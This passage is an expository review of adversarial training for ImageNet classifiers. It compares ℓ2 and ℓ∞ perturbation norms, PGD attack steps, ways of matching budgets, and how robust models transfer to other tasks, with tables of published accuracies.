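# Choice of perturbation norm in adversarial training and its effect on transfer from pretrained ImageNet models

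## Background: adversarial training and transfer learning

Adversarial training makes neural networks more resistant to inputs altered to fool them. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image to raise the network's loss (its numerical measure of error), and the network learns from the changed image instead of the original. A norm, a mathematical measure of size, limits how large the change may be. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s for security and have since also used it in transfer learning, where a network trained on one large dataset becomes the starting point for a different task. In computer vision, that dataset is usually ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

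Nearly all of this work uses either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. The choice affects which attacks a network can withstand. It is less clear whether it also affects how useful the network is for other tasks, and answering that requires defining a few terms carefully.

### One altered photograph

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that a network misclassifies even though it looks almost identical to one the network classifies correctly. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network output it. They altered a set of unrelated pictures so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, classified every one as "ostrich".

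*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the example people usually cite. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, and moved each value by 0.007 in the direction that increased it. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

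Their explanation is that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n, even though each pixel value still changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to see can together change the sum substantially. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

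### The two training objectives

Write $h_\theta$ for a classifier with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ for the i-th of $m$ training images, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

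Nothing in this formula concerns the images that lie close to $x_i$, and adversarial examples live in that gap. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed closing it with a min-max objective, an idea from robust optimization with roots in Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1940s. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, write it with a general ℓp norm:

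$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values of image $i$. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss on image $i$, which is the problem an attacker faces. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Each adjustment changes which perturbation is worst, so the attack has to run again on every batch of images throughout training.

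A low value of this objective gives a kind of guarantee. If the loss on an image stays low even at the worst permitted perturbation, no permitted perturbation fools the network on that image. The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside the limit, and it holds for new images only if the robustness generalizes, as ordinary accuracy must.

It also assumes that the attack finds the maximum, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then pulls the perturbation back inside the limit. PGD(k) means k such steps. Mądry and colleagues tested this attack by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at different perturbations, but with very similar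 losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other attacks using gradients would not do much better. This is good experimental support but not a proof, and the images were much smaller than ImageNet's.

### Norms and budgets

The subscript p in the min-max objective selects the norm. For a perturbation with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, one entry per pixel value, the two that matter are

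$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. For example, a perturbation that changes 10,000 values by 0.01 each has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01. A second perturbation that changes only one value, by 0.5, has a norm of 0.5 under both. The first perturbation is therefore larger than the second under ℓ2 but smaller under ℓ∞.

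The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image divides that range into 255 steps, so researchers write ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets every value in the image change by up to four steps. Researchers write ℓ2 budgets as plain numbers, such as 0.5 or 3. The two norms measure different things, so an ℓ2 budget of 3 cannot be compared directly with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. At ε = 0, the only allowed perturbation is zero, and the min-max objective reduces to the ordinary training objective. A network trained with ε = 0 is a standard model, and one trained with a positive budget is a robust model.

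Both norms are rough proxies for whether two images look the same. For example, shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left barely changes how it looks, but can produce a large perturbation under either norm. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, but settled on ℓ∞ and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future work.

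### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Evaluating a robust model requires both clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attack perturbs each image within a stated norm and budget. Robust accuracy means very little without its norm and budget, and it also depends on the attack, because a weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one finds. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, lists its ImageNet models' clean accuracy alongside their accuracy under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, as the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

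Robust models are less accurate on clean images than standard models, and years of work have not eliminated the gap. *VanillaBench* (2026) compiled robust ImageNet models at the 4/255 budget and found clean accuracies from 50% to 84%, against 93.58% for its standard reference model. This comparison overstates the effect of robustness because the networks also differ in design, but a substantial gap remained when the paper compared each robust model with a standard one of the same or a closely related architecture.

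### Transfer learning and its three forms

Training a large network from scratch takes more labelled images and computing power than many projects have. Transfer learning instead takes a network already trained on ImageNet, the source model, and reuses it for a new target task, such as telling apart bird species or types of aircraft. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer uses them to classify the image. Transfer works because features that separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes often help separate other classes too.

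The methods differ in how much of the source model they retrain.

- **Fixed-feature transfer**, also called linear probing, freezes the source model and trains only a new linear classifier on its features. It is cheap, and any difference between two source models of the same design comes down to their features.
- **Partial fine-tuning** retrains the final classifier together with the last few blocks of layers. Utrera and colleagues retrained zero, one, three or nine blocks of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Zero blocks amounts to fixed-feature transfer, while nine blocks takes in more than half of the network.
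- **Full-network transfer** retrains all the weights and uses the source model only as a starting point. It costs more and usually ends with higher accuracy.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared fine-tuning the full network with training a linear classifier on frozen features. Fine-tuning did better in 179 of 192 pairings of a network with a dataset, but the linear classifier did as well or better when the target task had only 47 to about 800 images in total. Starting from a pretrained model also saved time, even where it added little accuracy. Fine-tuning came close to its best performance in 26 passes through the data on average, compared with 444 for training from scratch.

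Comparisons between norms depend heavily on the form of transfer. Frozen features retain the effects of adversarial training. Retraining every weight on a large target dataset can overwrite much of these effects, so differences between source models should be smaller in that case.

### Why robust models looked like a bad starting point

Kornblith and colleagues tested what most of the field had assumed without checking, that a better ImageNet model is a better source model. They compared 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% on 12 target datasets that included food, flowers, textures and cars. Since a gain of one percentage point means more at 99% accuracy than at 50%, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1−p)), before averaging over the datasets. ImageNet accuracy then correlated with transfer accuracy at r = 0.99 for fixed features and r = 0.96 for full-network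 transfer.

Those high numbers came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained with the same settings. With publicly available versions of the networks, the fixed-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant. The researchers traced the difference to four choices in the training procedure, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and label smoothing (training toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label). Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on fixed-feature transfer was about as large as the gap between the worst and best networks. So a training method can make features worse for other tasks while barely changing ImageNet accuracy, and there is no obvious reason why the reverse could not happen.

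Later studies found that the relation also depends on the target task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noted that all 12 earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. They tested six from other sources, including satellite images and retinal scans, and on four of them newer, more accurate architectures gave little or no improvement. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, found that ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation among 46 more recent models on a set of ecology tasks. The relation is therefore strongest for web photographs like those in the first studies.

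Robust models are an exception to the trend in the Kornblith study, where models with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same 12 datasets. Its standard ResNet-50 reached 75.80% accuracy on ImageNet, and its robust version, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, reached 62.83%. This 13-point gap is wider than the entire range of accuracies in the Kornblith study, so by that study's trend the robust model should have transferred much worse. Yet in July 2020 both Salman and colleagues and Utrera and colleagues reported that robust models generally transfer better than standard ones.

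According to Utrera and colleagues, Ali Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that a robust ImageNet model was less accurate than a standard one after transfer to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That model was trained with an ℓ∞ limit, whereas Utrera and colleagues got the opposite result with an ℓ2 limit. The norm is an obvious possible explanation, but the comparison alone cannot establish it because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

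### Three separate questions

Discussions of these results often conflate three questions. One is whether a robust source model gives higher clean accuracy on the target task than a standard model of the same architecture. The 2020 papers mainly addressed this question.

Another question is whether ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training produces the better source model. A study that compares only ℓ2-robust and standard models can't answer this, even if the ℓ2-robust models do better. Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models directly is also difficult, because their perturbation budgets are on different scales and a poorly chosen ε can make either norm look worse than it is.

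The last question is whether robustness survives transfer, as measured by robust accuracy on the target task. Higher clean accuracy on that task is not evidence of robustness. Transfer normally uses the ordinary training objective, which has no inner maximum, so once the weights start to change, nothing in the objective keeps them robust. A robust model could therefore be an excellent starting point and still lose its robustness during training on the target task.

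## What the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow the training attack to do

The training attack, PGD, uses the same procedure under either norm, but the norm defines what counts as a small change. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore alter the same photograph differently, and a network trained against one may learn to ignore features that a network trained against the other still uses.

### One step of PGD

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. PGD looks at all steps of a fixed size α and takes the one that raises the loss most, judging by $g$. Since the norm measures the size of the step, the best step differs. Utrera and colleagues derive both versions:

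$$\text{ℓ2:}\quad \delta \leftarrow P\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{ℓ∞:}\quad \delta \leftarrow P\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

The ℓ2 step divides the gradient by its length, so it changes each pixel value in proportion to that value's effect on the loss. The ℓ∞ step keeps only the gradient's signs, so it moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full step size α, however little that value affects the loss.

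For an image with three values and a gradient of (12, −4, 3), which has length 13, the ℓ2 step changes the values by 0.92α, −0.31α and 0.23α. The ℓ∞ step changes them by α, −α and α. The panda perturbation of Goodfellow and colleagues was a single ℓ∞ step with α = 0.007.

The projection $P$ replaces a perturbation that exceeds the budget with the nearest one inside it. Under ℓ2, it multiplies the perturbation by ε/‖δ‖2, which shortens it but keeps its direction. Under ℓ∞, it clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, which can change the direction. Implementations usually also keep the altered pixel values between 0 and 1.

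Salman and colleagues used three attack steps of size 2ε/3, where ε is the perturbation budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, each step moves a pixel value by about 2.7/255. Two steps in the same direction would move it by about 5.3/255, so the projection cuts the change to 4/255. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, each step has length 2. Two steps in the same direction would give a length of 4, so the projection shrinks the change to every pixel value by a quarter, which brings the length back to 3.

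### How much loss each attack can add

For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly $g\cdot\delta$, the sum of each gradient entry times the change to that pixel value. The most an attack can add within its budget is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta=\epsilon\,\|g\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1,$$

where ‖g‖1, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 result is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: $g\cdot\delta$ never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and equals it when δ points along $g$. For ℓ∞, each term $g_j\delta_j$ is at most $\epsilon|g_j|$, and every term reaches that limit when δ is ε times the sign of $g$. In the three-value example, the ℓ2 attack adds up to 13ε and the ℓ∞ attack up to 19ε.

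Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that if half the training loss comes from clean images and half from attacked ones, then to a first approximation the network minimizes its ordinary loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual, so ℓ∞ training penalizes the sum of the absolute gradient entries and ℓ2 training penalizes the gradient's length.

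A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and picks the class by the score's sign. An attack of size ε can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖2 under ℓ2 or ε‖w‖1 under ℓ∞, and both bounds are exact. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the classes therefore has size $|w\cdot x+b|$ divided by the dual norm of the weights. Croce and Hein (2019) apply this formula to the linear pieces of a neural network in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*.

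Suppose one linear classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each. Both weight vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.4 can shift either classifier's score by 0.4. But their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 100, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 4/255 can shift the first score by only 0.016 and the second by 1.57. ℓ∞ training therefore pushes a linear classifier toward a few large weights, much as the ℓ1 penalty in lasso regression sets many coefficients to zero. ℓ2 training also favours small weights, but it does not favour concentrated weights over spread-out ones.

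Deep networks may not behave this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties and attacks of both kinds, and the choice of norm made almost no difference once they rescaled the budgets. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient, averaged over images, were nearly proportional across the networks, as would be expected if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. Training that reduced one norm therefore also reduced the other. The test used attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, so it is weaker evidence about the larger budgets common on ImageNet, where the first-order approximation is also less reliable.

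### The geometry at ImageNet size

The set of perturbations within a budget is called a ball, although only the ℓ2 ball is round. With two pixel values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. The square's corners are √2 times as far from the centre as its sides. With d values the factor is √d, because

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this inequality to extend its proofs from ℓ2 to other norms. That works for a proof, but the conversion is of little use for comparing two trained models. At ImageNet size, d is 150,528, so the conversion can be off by a factor of up to √d, or about 388.

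An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 can change all 150,528 values by the full 4/255, which gives the perturbation an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the common ℓ2 budget of 3. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255.

However, the ℓ2 attack can change some values more than others. Its budget limits the sum of squared changes to 9, which is enough to turn three pixels from black to white (nine values, each changed by 1) or to change 36 values by 0.5. The ℓ∞ budget rules out both. The ℓ2 attack could also change about 36,600 values, roughly a quarter of the image, by 4/255 each.

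The ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball only if its budget is no larger than the ℓ∞ budget, and the ℓ∞ ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball only if the ℓ2 budget is at least √d times the ℓ∞ budget. Between these limits, neither ball contains the other. For an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the limits are ℓ2 budgets of 0.016 and 6.1. Perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.5, so training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 covers all of them.

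Croce and Hein found that, on normally trained networks, none of the adversarial images from ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks lay inside the other norm's ball. This pair is more extreme than ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The difference between two overlapping balls would matter less if attacks tended to end up in the overlap.

### An example with two features

Suppose the images in two classes differ in only two features. Feature A is a single pixel value that is 0.5 higher in one class. Feature B is a faint pattern across 10,000 other pixel values, each 0.01 higher in that same class.

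An attack defeats a classifier that relies on one feature if it can move that feature to the midpoint between the classes, where it no longer distinguishes them. For A, this requires a change of 0.25 to one value, which has a norm of 0.25 under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For B, it requires a change of 0.005 to each of 10,000 values, which has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.005 and an ℓ2 norm of √10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, the attack can erase the faint, widespread feature B but not the strong, concentrated feature A. This budget is three times what the attack needs for B, but only a sixteenth of what it needs for A. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, the attack can erase A, which requires 0.25, but not B, which requires 0.5.

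The linear classifier that best withstands the ℓ∞ attack puts all its weight on A, since any weight on B makes it easier to fool. The one that best withstands the ℓ2 attack weights each pixel value in proportion to the difference between the classes in that value. B then accounts for 80% of the gap in score between the classes, but A still contributes, and the classifier withstands budgets up to 0.56, compared with 0.5 using B alone. ℓ2 training would thus reduce the role of A without eliminating it.

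No linear classifier in this example is robust to both attacks. To be robust to the ℓ∞ attack, it must rely almost entirely on A, and then the ℓ2 attack succeeds. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a similar result for ℓ∞ and ℓ1. In its artificial dataset, a classifier can gain some robustness to either kind of perturbation by ignoring some features, but never to both at once.

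Transfer may suffer if the target task needs a feature that the source model has learned to ignore. Salman and colleagues used a one-pixel example much like feature A to suggest why some target datasets favour small budgets. Features in real photographs overlap, and networks combine pixel values in nonlinear ways, so the example with feature A shows only that the norm can change which features survive training. Whether it does so in ImageNet models, for instance in their use of shapes or fine detail, is an empirical question.

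### Matching the budgets

An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation across the image, while an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a fair comparison of the two kinds of training needs a rule for pairing their budgets.

One solution is to pair models with equal clean accuracy. This is probably the most useful match for studying transfer, because ImageNet accuracy can itself affect how well a model transfers. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 62.83% with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 63.86% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. But the match depends on the network. With the same budgets, the ℓ2 model was more accurate for the smaller ResNet-18 (53.12% against 52.49%) and less accurate for a ResNet-50 of twice the width (66.90% against 68.41%).

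Another option is to give the two balls equal volume. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε∞, so its volume is $(2\epsilon_\infty)^d$. The volume of the ℓ2 ball is $\pi^{d/2}\epsilon_2^{\,d}/\Gamma(d/2+1)$, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Setting these equal and using Stirling's approximation for large d gives

$$\epsilon_2\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi e}}\;\sqrt{d}\;\epsilon_\infty\approx 0.484\,\sqrt{d}\;\epsilon_\infty .$$

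For an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the matching ℓ2 budget is 2.95. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead match the typical change per pixel value, which removes the factor of 0.484 and gives 6.1. At a budget of 6.1, the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, so the ℓ2 attack can use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attack, as well as others.

For ResNet-50, these rules give the following ℓ2 budgets. The clean-accuracy column interpolates linearly between the budgets that Salman and colleagues trained.

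| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget with equal clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget with equal volume | ℓ2 budget with equal change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 1/255 | 72.05% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 69.10% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 63.86% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 54.53% | above 5 | 5.9 | 12.2 |

Clean accuracy and volume agree surprisingly well as ways to compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and by both measures the usual budgets of 3 (ℓ2) and 4/255 (ℓ∞) are close. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the volume calculation does not involve a network. Volume is also an odd measure of an attack's strength, because an attack needs only one harmful perturbation and the number of others around it is mostly irrelevant. In 150,528 dimensions, raising the ℓ2 budget from 2.95 to 3 multiplies the ball's volume by more than 10^1,000 but hardly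 changes what the attack can do.

Matching models by robust accuracy is circular, though it seems the most natural choice. If one model scores 40% against ℓ2 attacks and another scores 40% against ℓ∞ attacks, calling them equally robust assumes that the two test budgets were equally demanding, which is what needs to be shown. Testing both models on a third kind of attack avoids this assumption, but the result then depends on whether that attack resembles one norm more than the other.

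In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by testing a wide range of budgets for each attack instead of looking for a single matched pair. Adversarial training should barely reduce accuracy at the smallest budget, while at the largest the attack should either reduce it substantially or alter images enough to confuse people. The researchers draw only conclusions that hold however the two scales correspond.

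### Whether robustness carries over between norms

Published findings conflict on whether robustness carries over from one norm to another. *Generalist++* (2025) cites earlier work showing that robustness drops sharply when the training and test norms differ, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that protection against attacks in one norm also protects against attacks in others.

Kang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on 100 of ImageNet's classes, at full resolution. They used 32 attacks of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, an attack on the values that JPEG compression stores, and an "elastic" attack that shifts pixels smoothly. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 1/255 to 32/255 and the ℓ2 budgets from 0.6 to 18.8. They trained networks against each type of attack at a range of budgets, then tested every network against every attack.

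Networks trained on ℓ2 attacks did slightly worse than networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks when tested against ℓ∞, and better against every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues paired an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, which is larger than the ℓ2 budget that matching by clean accuracy or volume would give. But the pattern held at every budget where ℓ∞ training helped. Against the stronger half of the attacks, the network trained with the largest ℓ2 budget also did about as well as the best ℓ∞ network or better, even when that ℓ∞ network was chosen separately for each attack. This result does not depend on how the budgets are paired. Kang and colleagues called this "some evidence" that ℓ2 is the more effective norm to train against. All the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that can aim for any wrong class.

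Robustness to one attack can also reduce robustness to another. Training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against every other type. The measured protection also depended on the range of attack budgets tested. When Kang and colleagues deliberately left out the weaker elastic attacks, training on the other types seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks, but testing the full range showed that it clearly protected against the weak ones.

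Later tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes showed a similar asymmetry in ResNet-50, but not in every architecture. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tested existing robust models under several norms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) trained newer architectures on ℓ∞ attacks alone and tested them at the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

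| Model | Training norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 2 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | Croce and Hein (2021) |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | Croce and Hein (2021) |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | ℓ∞ | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | Croce and Hein (2021) |
| XCiT-S (transformer) | ℓ∞ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | Croce and Hein (2021) |
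| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ℓ∞ | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ℓ∞ | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | Singh and colleagues |

The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 is only 5 points behind the ℓ∞-trained one on ℓ∞ attacks, but 23 points ahead on ℓ2 attacks. The two transformers roughly match or beat the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 on ℓ2 attacks without any ℓ2 training. The ConvNeXt rows differ only in the stem, the first layers of the network. One version cuts the image into separate patches and the other uses overlapping convolutions. This small change has almost no effect on ℓ∞ accuracy but adds 10 points under ℓ2. How well robustness carries over therefore depends on the architecture as well as the norm.

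The asymmetry also depends on the budgets. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found it reversed. Their ℓ∞-trained network trailed the ℓ2-trained one by 9 points on ℓ2 attacks (59.7% against 68.7%), while the ℓ2-trained network trailed by 21 points on ℓ∞ attacks (27.3% against 48.1%). The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of about 0.84 would match the volume of the ℓ∞ ball, so the ℓ2 network had trained against a comparatively weak attack. Its higher clean accuracy (88.9% against 84.0%) is consistent with this. The mismatch in budgets could explain much of the reversal.

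*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, training only on ℓ∞ attacks, and compared the networks' rankings on clean images, ordinary corruptions such as blur, and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. After full-network training, the average rank correlation between these tests was about 0.8, so networks that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Accuracy can still drop a lot from one norm to the next when the rank correlation is high.

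A model trained on one norm can also adapt quickly to the other. Croce and Hein took the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 and trained it on ℓ∞ attacks for one epoch, a single pass through ImageNet. Its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 25.0% to 31.5%, slightly above that of the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ from the start, while its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell only from 40.5% to 40.1%. This suggests that the two norms produce some of the same features, since one epoch would probably not be enough to learn an entirely different set.

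## How robust ImageNet classifiers are trained

In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained dozens of ImageNet classifiers with one recipe, varying only the network, the norm and the perturbation budget. Newer recipes produce far more robust models, but almost all of them use only ℓ∞ attacks, so the 2020 models are still the natural choice for comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training.

### The 2020 recipe

Each network starts from random weights and trains for 90 epochs on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after every batch of images. With 512 images per batch, SGD makes about 2,500 adjustments per epoch and 225,000 in all. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 carries most of each adjustment into the next, and weight decay of 0.0001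 pulls the weights slightly toward zero.

Standard and robust models share all these settings, and robust training adds only a three-step PGD attack on every batch. The three steps of 2ε/3 can together cover 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the attack can change direction and still reach the edge.

Salman and colleagues chose standard settings and few tricks so that others could easily repeat the work. This also makes their models easy to compare with one another. However, they did not tune the recipe for robustness, and most of the later gains came from such tuning.

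They used nine ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets. For ResNet-50, clean accuracy on ImageNet came out as follows.

| Norm | Budget | Clean accuracy | Change from standard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 75.80% | |
| ℓ2 | 0.01 | 75.68% | −0.12 |
| ℓ2 | 0.03 | 75.76% | −0.04 |
| ℓ2 | 0.05 | 75.59% | −0.21 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 74.78% | −1.02 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 74.14% | −1.66 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 73.16% | −2.64 |
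| ℓ2 | 1 | 70.43% | −5.37 |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 62.83% | −12.97 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 56.13% | −19.67 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5/255 | 73.73% | −2.07 |
| ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 72.05% | −3.75 |
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 69.10% | −6.70 |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 63.86% | −11.94 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 54.53% | −21.27 |

The three smallest ℓ2 budgets are tiny and barely reduce accuracy. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 0.05 changes each pixel value by about a thirtieth of one 8-bit step, too little for an ordinary image file to store.

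The smallest ℓ∞ budget, 0.5/255, lowers accuracy by 2 points, a drop between those for ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. The five ℓ2 models with the smallest budgets therefore have no ℓ∞ counterpart. This complicates a comparison of norms, because Salman and colleagues found that small ℓ2 budgets worked best for most of their target datasets. Choosing the best budget for each norm from these models would favor ℓ2, which has more budgets to choose from.

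How much clean accuracy a model loses in adversarial training also depends on the network. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points and ResNet-50 loses 13.0. Widening ResNet-50 reduces the loss to 10.1 points at twice the width and 8.2 at four times the width. ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, loses the most, dropping from 64.25% to 42.87%.

Size only partly explains the loss. VGG-16, an older design with more than five times as many weights as ResNet-50, loses 16.9 points. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) shows the same weakness on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a budget of 3, VGG-16 lost 16 points, while DenseNet-161, which has less than a fifth as many weights, lost only 7.

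### What changed by 2023

Singh and colleagues revised the training recipe for newer networks. Their main test case was ConvNeXt-T, a modernized relative of ResNet-50 with a similar number of weights. They trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, using two steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They also tested each model on ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 75.

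The baseline started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs with random cropping as the only augmentation. Singh and colleagues then added three changes one after another, with both the usual patch stem and a convolutional stem. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it for the same stem.

| Stem | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random start, basic augmentation | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
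| Patch | + start from a standard model | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| Patch | + heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Patch | + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional | Random start, basic augmentation | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Convolutional | + start from a standard model | 69.1% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
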